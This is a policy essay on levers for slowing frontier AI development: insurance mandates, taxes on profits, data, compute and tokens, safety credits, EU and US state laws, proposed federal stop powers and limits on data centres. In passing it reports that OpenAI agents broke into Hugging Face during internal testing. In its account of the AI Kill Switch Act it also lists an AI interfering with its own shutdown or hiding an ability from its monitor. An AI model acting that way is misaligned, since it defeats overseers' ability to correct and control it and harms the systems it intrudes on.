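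Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to do so. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion, while WR Berkley's wording would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

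A filing gives an insurer the option of excluding AI, so the number of filings doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has threatened to send clients elsewhere if their insurers impose the exclusions. Where the exclusions apply, they affect AI's business users more directly than its developers. A business that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes may buy less from OpenAI, which would lower R, the developer's expected revenue.

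Frontier developers could easily afford the premiums if the cover existed. Trout assumes that American insurers charge 2–3% of the amount they insure on average. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400–600 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Insurers might charge far more for a risk they understand so poorly, but even 10% would come to only $2 billion. Compulsory insurance is therefore more likely to slow these companies through its conditions, or an insurer's refusal to cover them, than through its price.

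Most of the developed proposals for compulsory cover still come from researchers such as Trout and Gabriel Weil. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could use safety problems reported under the White House Accord to deny executives cover against personal lawsuits. Others want insurance to help AI spread. Allen (2026) treats it as "an accelerator, not a brake" in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, which would make developers less careful unless the government charged them according to their risk.

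### If insurers refuse

If the law forbade developers to train or release general models without insurance, an insurer's refusal would work like the loss of a licence. The developer would have to satisfy the insurer, find another one or stop. This would be useful if insurers refused only careless developers, but an insurer that fears thousands of simultaneous claims may refuse every developer, however careful. With the policies on sale in late 2026, requiring $20 billion of cover would stop every frontier developer.

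If the law required insurance only for public release, a developer that couldn't get it could still use the model internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so such a requirement would not have applied.

Legislators can reduce the effect by letting developers prove that they could pay claims themselves. A company with $130 billion could meet a $20 billion requirement this way. This would avoid moral hazard because the company would stay responsible for its own losses, but no insurer would inspect it.

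The nuclear law avoids a shutdown in another way, since the U.S. Code requires large reactors to carry only as much cover as private insurers will sell. When the scheme began, insurers would sell at most $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Under the same rule, a frontier developer that could find only $300 million of cover would need only that much, so insurers' reluctance would weaken the requirement.

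Congress might also step in if insurers' refusals threatened an industry it wanted to keep. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of their losses from future attacks. Trout says the programme does not try to charge according to risk, and cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

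## Taxes on profits, computing and data

Unlike insurance, a tax can work without an estimate of how risky a developer is, as long as officials can measure what they tax, such as profit, chips or sales. In Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025), the law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah gives the example of alcohol. The United States abandoned its ban and found that a heavy tax was a better way to discourage drinking.

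### Why the tax base matters

The tax base is what a government taxes. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 40% chance of earning 35, but otherwise earns nothing. Its average earnings are 14, so its expected gain is 4.

| Tax | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| 40% of profit, with full relief for losses | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 40% of profit, with no relief | 15 | 10 | 0 |
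| 40% of what the developer spends | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 40% of revenue | 11 | 10 | −1.6 |

With full relief for losses, the government takes 40% of any profit but also bears 40% of any loss, so the project goes ahead, as it would at any tax rate below 100%. Without relief, the developer bears the whole loss but keeps only 60% of any profit, so the project is no longer worth the risk.

American tax law falls between these two cases because companies can carry losses forward and deduct them from later profits. A company that fails never gets this relief, while one with other profitable businesses may get it at once. At a rate of 80%, Google could still expect to gain 0.8 from the project if it could deduct the loss from its advertising profits, while a company with no other income would expect to lose 4. A profit tax could therefore move AI development towards the largest technology firms, unless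 the law let companies deduct AI losses only from AI profits.

### Taking a share of the profits

In 2023 a forum post proposed taxing AI profits to make AI less attractive to investors. Its author asked readers how feasible rates of 20% and of 80% or more would be. The tax could apply to AI developers or to any business using certain models, but not to non-profit research. Without relief for losses, a 20% tax would leave an expected gain of 2 in the example, so only the higher rate would stop the project. Neither rate would keep a finished model off the market, because even at 80% its developer would keep a fifth of the profit.

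A profit tax would collect little from OpenAI and Anthropic while they make losses, but investors who expected the tax to last would pay less for the companies' shares today.

The Windfall Clause, a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit, is a milder idea. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed rates that rise with the company's yearly profit as a share of world output:

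| Profit as a share of world output | Portion of that profit given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $100 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of profit, which is more than Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. In the paper's example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, gives away $488 billion, just under 10%.

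O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that point and would then pay the same sum every year. They put the expected cost at about $650 million after discounting by 10% a year, though their assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion. Neither figure would deter a large company. But if the payments had a 10% chance of starting in 2036, the expected cost in 2026 would be roughly $200 billion. They therefore wanted companies to sign before any had a serious prospect of such profits.

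Investors might prefer a company that hadn't signed the clause. To address this, the proposal suggested that a company could give away shares instead of cash, and offer new investors shares with a better claim on its profits. In an online discussion of the *FHI Report*, a longer version of the proposal, a former stock analyst replied that paying in shares makes little difference. A company that owes cash can sell shares to raise it, and one that has given away shares can buy others back. Exempting new shares from the clause would attract investors, but the company could then issue so many that the clause covered only 1% of its stock, and buy back that 1%.

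One of the proposal's authors then suggested creating low-ranking shares at signing and putting them in a trust. This would make the promise harder to escape, but it doesn't really solve the original problem, because investors still get less if the company succeeds, whatever form the gift takes.

The analyst also calculated that a 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment would reduce a 20% return to 5%. That overstates the usual effect, since the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. With a 20% windfall payment, the return would be 11%. He accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation and compared it to a fuel tax that pays for roads. Profit is only a rough guide to the danger from AI, much as fuel use is only a rough guide to the wear a vehicle causes. He would prefer to tax the harm itself if anyone could measure it.

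Companies might still benefit from signing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* presents a model in which joining benefits companies in a wide range of situations, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. But they might not keep the promise. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A government could impose the same rates as a tax. Every developer in the country would have to pay, so none would gain by refusing to sign. In Gan's model, a tax slows the race only if it takes the most from the winner, as rising rates would. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but a clause needs only a few companies to agree and can send money abroad.

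In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in new shares. Fast-growing companies that make losses pay no income tax, but they can still issue shares, which requires no cash. A public stake of one tenth in Anthropic would be worth $150 billion at the company's listing value.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this to slow AI because investors would put in less if they owned less, and because the public's representatives could vote to pause harmful projects. For an established company, the effect on investment may be small. The public would own a tenth of the company's money and chips as well as a tenth of its future profits, so private owners would still expect 3.6 from the project in the example. The tax would discourage founders more if each new company had to hand over shares at the start. Founders who invested the whole 10 and kept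 90% of the earnings would expect only 2.6.

The government could also use the public's votes to encourage a developer's growth, because it makes money when a developer it partly owns grows. Existing owners would probably sue, arguing that the tax takes their property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress has very broad power to tax and that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them.

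### Taxing data and computing

Taxes on training raise C, the cost of training, and discourage building more directly. A second forum post from 2023 proposed a data tax. In its simplest form, the formula is

Tax = Φ(P, D₂) − Φ(P, D₁), where Φ(P, D) = max(γPD − cap, 0)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. D₁ is the amount of data, in bytes, used to train the model before the new training, and D₂ is the total afterwards. The rate, γ, depends on the type of data, and the cap exempts small projects. Subtracting the earlier figure prevents developers from avoiding the tax by training in many small stages, each below the cap.

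The proposed rate is set so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, ignoring the cap. At the same rate, a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. The formula multiplies parameters by data, so a medical or scientific model can use a lot of data and still owe almost nothing if it has few parameters.

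A large narrow model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9 terabytes of genetic data, would still owe about $46 million unless officials set a lower rate for that type of data.

The size of the tax also depends on which data officials count. The 45 terabytes in the example was raw web text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3. After filtering, about 570 gigabytes remained, on which the tax would be less than $13 million. By 2026 developers were also training models on text that the models themselves produced while practising tasks, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count it.

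A steeper formula could put little or no tax on small models and make the largest ones unaffordable. But if a developer found a way to get the same abilities from half as many parameters, a $1 trillion tax could fall to almost nothing under a steep enough formula. Under the simple formula, it would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive.

Readers of the post objected that each extra tonne of pollution does about the same harm, whereas the first company to train a more capable AI model may create most of the danger. Charging a follower $1 billion to match that model would then achieve little. One reader suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the size of the leading one. Models that already exist would also escape the tax, which would give their owners an advantage over newcomers.

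The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the data tax resembles a tax on computing. Taxing computing directly would avoid arguments about which text counts. In the first example of the developer's decision, training cost 10 and the developer gained 3.5, so a tax of more than 35% on the cost of training would have stopped the developer from training the model. A tax on buying chips would be weaker than a tax on using them for training, because developers already have many chips and contracts for more.

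Economists mostly dislike the idea of taxing compute. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want governments to treat AI services sold to final users differently from the equipment that produces them. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, makes a similar distinction and regards a tax on chips and data centres as a tax on capital. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Someone who thinks the next general models are dangerous may accept slower growth to delay them.

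### Taxing tokens and electricity

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged $1 would owe 10 cents. They present the tax mainly as a way to replace the revenue from taxes on the wages of people who lose their jobs. They would exempt sales to other businesses, to interfere as little as possible with AI development. The tax would reduce R, the developer's revenue, but by less for a company like Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses.

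Irwin and colleagues prefer this to a computing tax partly because a computing tax falls as models become more efficient. If a developer halves the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens, the tax on that work also halves, though the work is just as valuable. Taxing training poses the same problem for supporters of slower development, because the charge shrinks as methods improve and gives developers another reason to improve them.

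Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a token tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. A 50-cent tax would add 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, but would double the price of one that costs 50 cents. A fixed charge per token is therefore proportionally lightest on the most expensive models, which are often the most capable. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this problem.

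Several proposals had reached Congress by September 2026. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens or revenue to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The tax rate would depend on the unemployment rate, so the tax might do little to slow AI until many people had lost their jobs. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). That is about 0.2% of what the five largest technology spenders planned to invest in 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed taxing data centres' energy use (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*).

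Senator Ron Wyden would tax data centres' revenue at a low single-digit rate, and had promised a draft for the autumn (Nextgov, *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, 2026). Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax*, warns that this could take more than 100% of some data centres' profits. For example, a 3% revenue tax takes 30% of a company's profit if its profit margin is 10%, and 150% if its margin is 2%. Such a tax is a poor way to share gains but a strong deterrent, because a company must pay it even while making a loss.

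A tax raises no money from AI that it deters people from building. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes that a tax can slow AI or raise a lot of money, but can hardly do both. Politicians who want the revenue will tend to choose rates that allow most development to continue.

### Paying developers to work on safety

Tax credits could redirect a developer's work towards safety without making the developer smaller. The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel drafted a plan that would give developers credits for safety research and customers credits for buying safe AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). Developers that broke safety standards would face rising tax penalties, and the government would spend the money on public safety research.

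The tax credits for developers are modelled on an American credit for research on rare diseases, which drug companies would otherwise neglect. Narotzki explains in a review of the draft that the penalties would include extra tax on companies that release systems with preventable dangers. A company would also have to return its credits after a serious safety failure. The extra tax is the measure most likely to stop a developer from releasing a model.

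In the 2026 version of *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel emphasise the credits and making unsafe developers return tax benefits. They say the tax system can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". This approach may help the plan get through a Congress that wants to beat China, but it isn't meant to reduce the number of general models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a simpler 25% credit for frontier developers' research on security and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that, to qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings. In the group's example, a developer spends $40 million and $10 million of its income becomes tax-free. That would save the developer only $2.1 million at the 21%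 federal rate, whereas an ordinary credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

A developer that was going to spend $40 million anyway could use the saving from a tax credit to make its models more capable. Giving the credit only for increases in spending would prevent most of this. A credit is also worth little to a developer that makes losses and owes no income tax, unless the government pays it in cash.

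*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidizing a developer often improves safety if the developer cares much more about safety than its rivals, but can often do harm if it cares only somewhat more.

There is no accepted measure of safety research, and tax officials may be unable to distinguish such research from public relations. According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel respond that officials should start with broad types of spending they can check and refine the list later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. This approach is reasonable for work such as testing whether hackers can misuse a model, but less convincing for research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, because that research also makes the model easier to sell.

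### Tax breaks that already encourage the spending

Governments could also discourage development by ending tax breaks. Companies normally deduct the cost of long-lasting equipment over several years. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed them to deduct the full cost of most equipment at once, and restored the same treatment for research done in the United States. The total deduction is the same, but companies get the tax saving sooner.

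Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $2.1 billion. If it had to spread the deduction equally over five years, starting now, the saving would be worth about $1.75 billion today, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Ending the immediate deduction would therefore raise the after-tax cost of the chips by about 4%.

According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Warner has proposed ending the immediate deduction for data centres that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. The cost would fall first on profitable firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, which might pass some of it on to the developers that rent their computers. OpenAI gains less from claiming the deduction itself because it has no profit to offset.

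More than 30 states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6% tax rate, ending the exemption would add $600 million to a $10 billion order. If only one state ended its exemption, companies might build in another. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment receiving the state's exemption would not have come there without it.

The best-known estimate of how research responds to tax comes from *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002). It found that in nine rich countries, a 10% fall in the cost of research raised spending on it by about 1% in the short run and about 10% in the long run. If cost increases work the same way, the 4% rise from losing the immediate deduction would eventually reduce research by about 4%, and a 40% charge on research would reduce it by about 3% at first and 29% eventually.

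These figures are only a rough guide to how frontier developers would respond, because the study covered ordinary industries and mostly modest changes in cost. AI developers might respond less because they fear falling behind, or more because they depend on investors. The slow response is a particular problem for AI, where the next few years may matter most.

Recent history also suggests that tax breaks are a minor part of the decision. From 2022 to 2024, American companies had to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years, and by 2023 the immediate deduction for equipment was shrinking too. Spending on AI still grew rapidly during those years.

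### Avoidance and lost safety research

Any special tax on AI needs a definition of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single token or count a single robot. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that income is hard to define too, yet governments have taxed it for a century. They would let the Treasury write the definition and amend it as companies found ways around it. Officials could also check a company's tax return against what it tells investors and customers about its AI, and large customers would have to report their purchases.

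An AI company can easily move its profits on paper by transferring ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and recording the profits there. A company like Google would also have to say how much of its search revenue comes from AI. Taxing sales where the customer lives avoids some of these problems, and Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the number of tokens sold. If the count was unreliable, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now every audit would require inspecting the model. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers could also avoid the cloud provider's checks.

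Heavy taxes could also eliminate the jobs of safety researchers, many of whom work for frontier developers. The 2023 post on profits proposed using the tax revenue to pay for non-profit safety research instead. It estimated that the field had about 400 researchers, who would cost $160 million a year at $400,000 each. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026, so even a field ten times as large would be affordable.

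But the money might not go there. Casar's bill would spend it on jobs, and Salinas mentions public lands, housing and cleaning up hazardous waste. Researchers outside the companies would also need access to the newest models, which a tax wouldn't provide. A government would have to make that access a legal condition of training or selling the models.

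## Legal conditions on training and release

A government can attach conditions to training or releasing a general model, such as access for outside researchers, testing, a published safety plan, an outside audit or official permission. These all raise K, the cost of legal conditions in the developer's sum, but by very different amounts.

### What a condition costs

Complying with a rule takes staff and computing, waiting for approval delays sales, and breaking the rule risks a fine or, in the worst case, losing the right to sell the model. The developer in the first example gained $3.5 billion by building its model. If compliance costs $50 million, it reduces that gain by less than 2%. A 20% chance of a $1 billion fine reduces the expected gain by $0.2 billion, or about 6%.

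Delay can cost much more. If the model would earn its $12 billion evenly over two years, after which newer models replace it, each month of delay costs the developer $0.5 billion. A delay of more than seven months makes the project unprofitable. The loss is smaller if the same rule also delays rivals, because their newer models will arrive later too.

Losing the right to sell is worse still. Once the developer had spent $10 billion on training, releasing the model was worth $13.5 billion. If the government will permanently block release with probability p, the developer's expected gain before training, in billions of dollars, is 13.5(1 − p) − 10, which reaches zero when p is about 26%. So the risk of a permanent block can deter a developer even if it thinks it will probably get permission. The 26% threshold would be higher if the developer could profit from using the model internally. A three-month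 suspension costs the developer only $1.5 billion, so a 26% chance of one has an expected cost of about $0.4 billion.

### Fines and sales bans in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers that offer a general model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

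The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. A 3% fine would take about 11 days' revenue from a company with steady sales, but fewer days' revenue from one that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. By the end of October, the company was taking in 3% of that amount, $1.05 billion, every five days.

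The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer gets 20% of its revenue from the EU, a 55-day ban on sales there would cost it as much revenue as the largest fine, and a year's ban would cost nearly seven times the fine. But the developer would also save the cost of running the model for the customers it lost. If that cost is half of the revenue from those customers, a ban would have to last 110 days to match the fine, and a year's ban would cost a little over three times the fine.

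Even a permanent ban in Europe might not stop the project in the first example. The developer would lose a fifth of R, or $2.4 billion, but would still gain $1.1 billion from selling everywhere else. The Act's penalty for ignoring the Commission's request is another fine with the same limit, so how much the threat of a ban deters a developer depends partly on whether European businesses would keep buying a model that the Commission wanted off the market.

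### Disclosure laws in the American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million of revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate.

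New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes largely similar requirements, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

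These laws barely change the incentive to build. A developer could publish a report describing serious dangers in its model and still sell the model. California penalises a company for breaking its own plan, which gives the company a reason to promise little. An audit like Illinois's can reveal that a developer has broken its plan, but it doesn't help much if the plan is weak. The laws' main effect on incentives is probably indirect, since victims' lawyers, insurers and customers can use what a developer publishes.

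### Powers to stop a model

Three proposals before members of Congress in late 2026 would let the federal government stop a model. The broadest is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) there on the same day. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

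| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies | Companies that sell access to a system whose training used over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
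| What justifies stopping a model | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A near-term risk similar to the FRONTIER Act's |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The FRONTIER Act mostly imposes disclosure and audit duties like those in state laws, but with larger penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is still less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. The federal government would also set minimum standards for safety plans, so companies would have less freedom to make weak commitments.

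The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years, would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. It would assess whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers leave a similar comparison out of their own calculations. But the emergency power applies only when the risk is imminent, so a model might fail the assessment and stay on sale.

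If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

At its October run rate, Anthropic would lose $20 billion in revenue over 90 days without any sales. The civil penalty for defying an order is at most $10 million per violation per day, or $0.9 billion per violation over the same period. A company that considered only the fine might choose to pay it, which may be why the bill also makes wilful violations a crime. A company might make the same choice under the Kill Switch Act, whose largest penalty, $20 million a day, is about 9% of Anthropic's daily revenue, though the government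 could also ask a court to enforce an order.

Lieu's Kill Switch Act mostly responds to problems after they occur. The incidents that would justify an order include an AI interfering with its own shutdown, hiding an ability from the system that monitors it, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Some of these could happen before anyone was hurt, so the bill doesn't only respond to damage. *Mapping AI Policy* says that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, but that it requires predicting the harm and can restrict more than necessary.

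The kill switch bill may miss the kind of incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test with an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes incidents in testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but the Secretary would have had to find a risk of much greater harm than the attack caused.

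These powers would do little to discourage a developer that was confident in its safeguards from training a model. If it put the chance of a 90-day suspension at 5%, its expected loss in the example would be only $75 million. This is a good result if the confidence is justified, because the powers then burden only dangerous models. An overconfident developer would also go ahead, but an order could stop its model before the model did harm, which a damages award can't do. Anthropic's draft would deter less than the FRONTIER Act if developers expected judges to refuse some of the orders that a Secretary would have issued alone.

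All three proposals were still far from becoming law in early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. She had published a summary but not the full text by the end of November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lieu's bill was in committee, though he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Anthropic's proposal was an early private draft.

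Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Developers could not buy permission during the pause, so the size of R and S would matter only to a developer willing to break the law or move abroad.

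### Rules for models, uses or companies

Developers can sometimes avoid a rule by changing what they build, so it matters what triggers the rule. A law can apply to models with certain features, to particular uses of AI, or to companies of a certain size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for the company-based approach.

Critics of rules for models mainly object that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and programming than many frontier models. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and it did well partly because it spent longer working on each question. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below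 any threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't respond if better methods made dangerous models possible with less computing. The bill applies only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a developer could avoid its duties by building narrow models. Few would switch for this reason alone, however, because the duties cost so little compared with the revenue from a general model.

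A rule about uses might require a bank to assess an AI system before using it to decide who gets a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to burden developers too, because customers who face extra costs will buy less. This lowers the developer's revenue from a general model, but only slightly, because the model has thousands of uses and the rule affects one of them.

A law could regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. A company couldn't avoid the law by making a smaller or more efficient model, and the law could also cover models that the company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach would also help the government learn about dangers as they emerge. But it wouldn't encourage companies to switch from general models to narrow ones, because their duties would stay the same. The law could address this by imposing heavier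 conditions on these companies' general models.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Legal conditions can also make building models more attractive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to have a private body certify that they meet a high standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and oversee several competing certifiers.

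If certification costs the developer in the first example $0.1 billion and removes $0.3 billion of its expected damages, its gain from building rises from $3.5 billion to $3.7 billion. The same change would make a project that would have lost $0.1 billion worth doing. Because the plan is voluntary, a developer will join only if it expects to benefit, so the plan can't make building less attractive.

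Ball's plan could still make models safer. If the certifier required precautions that the developer would otherwise have skipped, and these prevented $1 billion of expected harm, the public would gain even though victims of the remaining misuse could no longer sue. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing for customers by lowering their standards. His plan suits a government that wants frontier developers to keep building but take more care. It would work against the goal of having fewer general models, because it removes the threat of lawsuits.

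### Limits on power and data centres

A government can also restrict what developers need for training. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, and in November American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. If a developer has bought $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years, each month they sit without electricity wastes about $170 million of their value.

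Limits on data centres apply to internal models as well as public ones, and officials can enforce them without measuring a model's abilities. But they also affect other uses, because the same buildings store hospital records and run narrow models. A developer short of power can give customers less computing and keep training its next general model. When nobody can build new data centres, existing ones also become more valuable, which favours the companies that already have them.

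Congress has mostly been moving the other way. In December it sent President Trump a bill to speed up federal permits, which would also make it harder for the government to revoke permits that an earlier administration had granted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). A future government that wanted to slow data-centre construction might therefore have fewer ways to do it. The same bill would make data centres pay more to connect to the grid, according to Volts' *The federal permitting bill has been updated. What changed?*

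A separate bill would direct state regulators to consider charging data centres above 100 megawatts the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. It passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The charge would raise C, the cost of training, but it is meant to protect other customers from higher electricity bills and would not limit how much a developer that paid it could build.

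### Privacy law and the advantage of size

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides better evidence of how compliance costs affect an industry. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in European and American technology companies in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). After the law took effect, the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. Some investors may have moved their money to the United States, in which case the comparison exaggerates the loss.

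Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps arriving each quarter fell by half. This response was much larger than most estimates of how taxes affect research, perhaps because many apps earned so little that even a small cost made them not worth keeping.

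Large companies coped better. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside services that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising and similar work. A week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of these services for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

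Frontier AI laws might favour large companies less than the GDPR did, because they exempt most small ones. A company that handles Europeans' personal data can fall under the GDPR with only a few employees, whereas California's main duties start at $500 million of revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would still take 4% of the revenue of a company just above that threshold, compared with about 0.02% of Anthropic's. The FRONTIER Act would impose its audits on companies with as little as $50 million of revenue over three years if they had spent $1 billion on AI development, so it could cover a well-funded start-up with hardly any customers.

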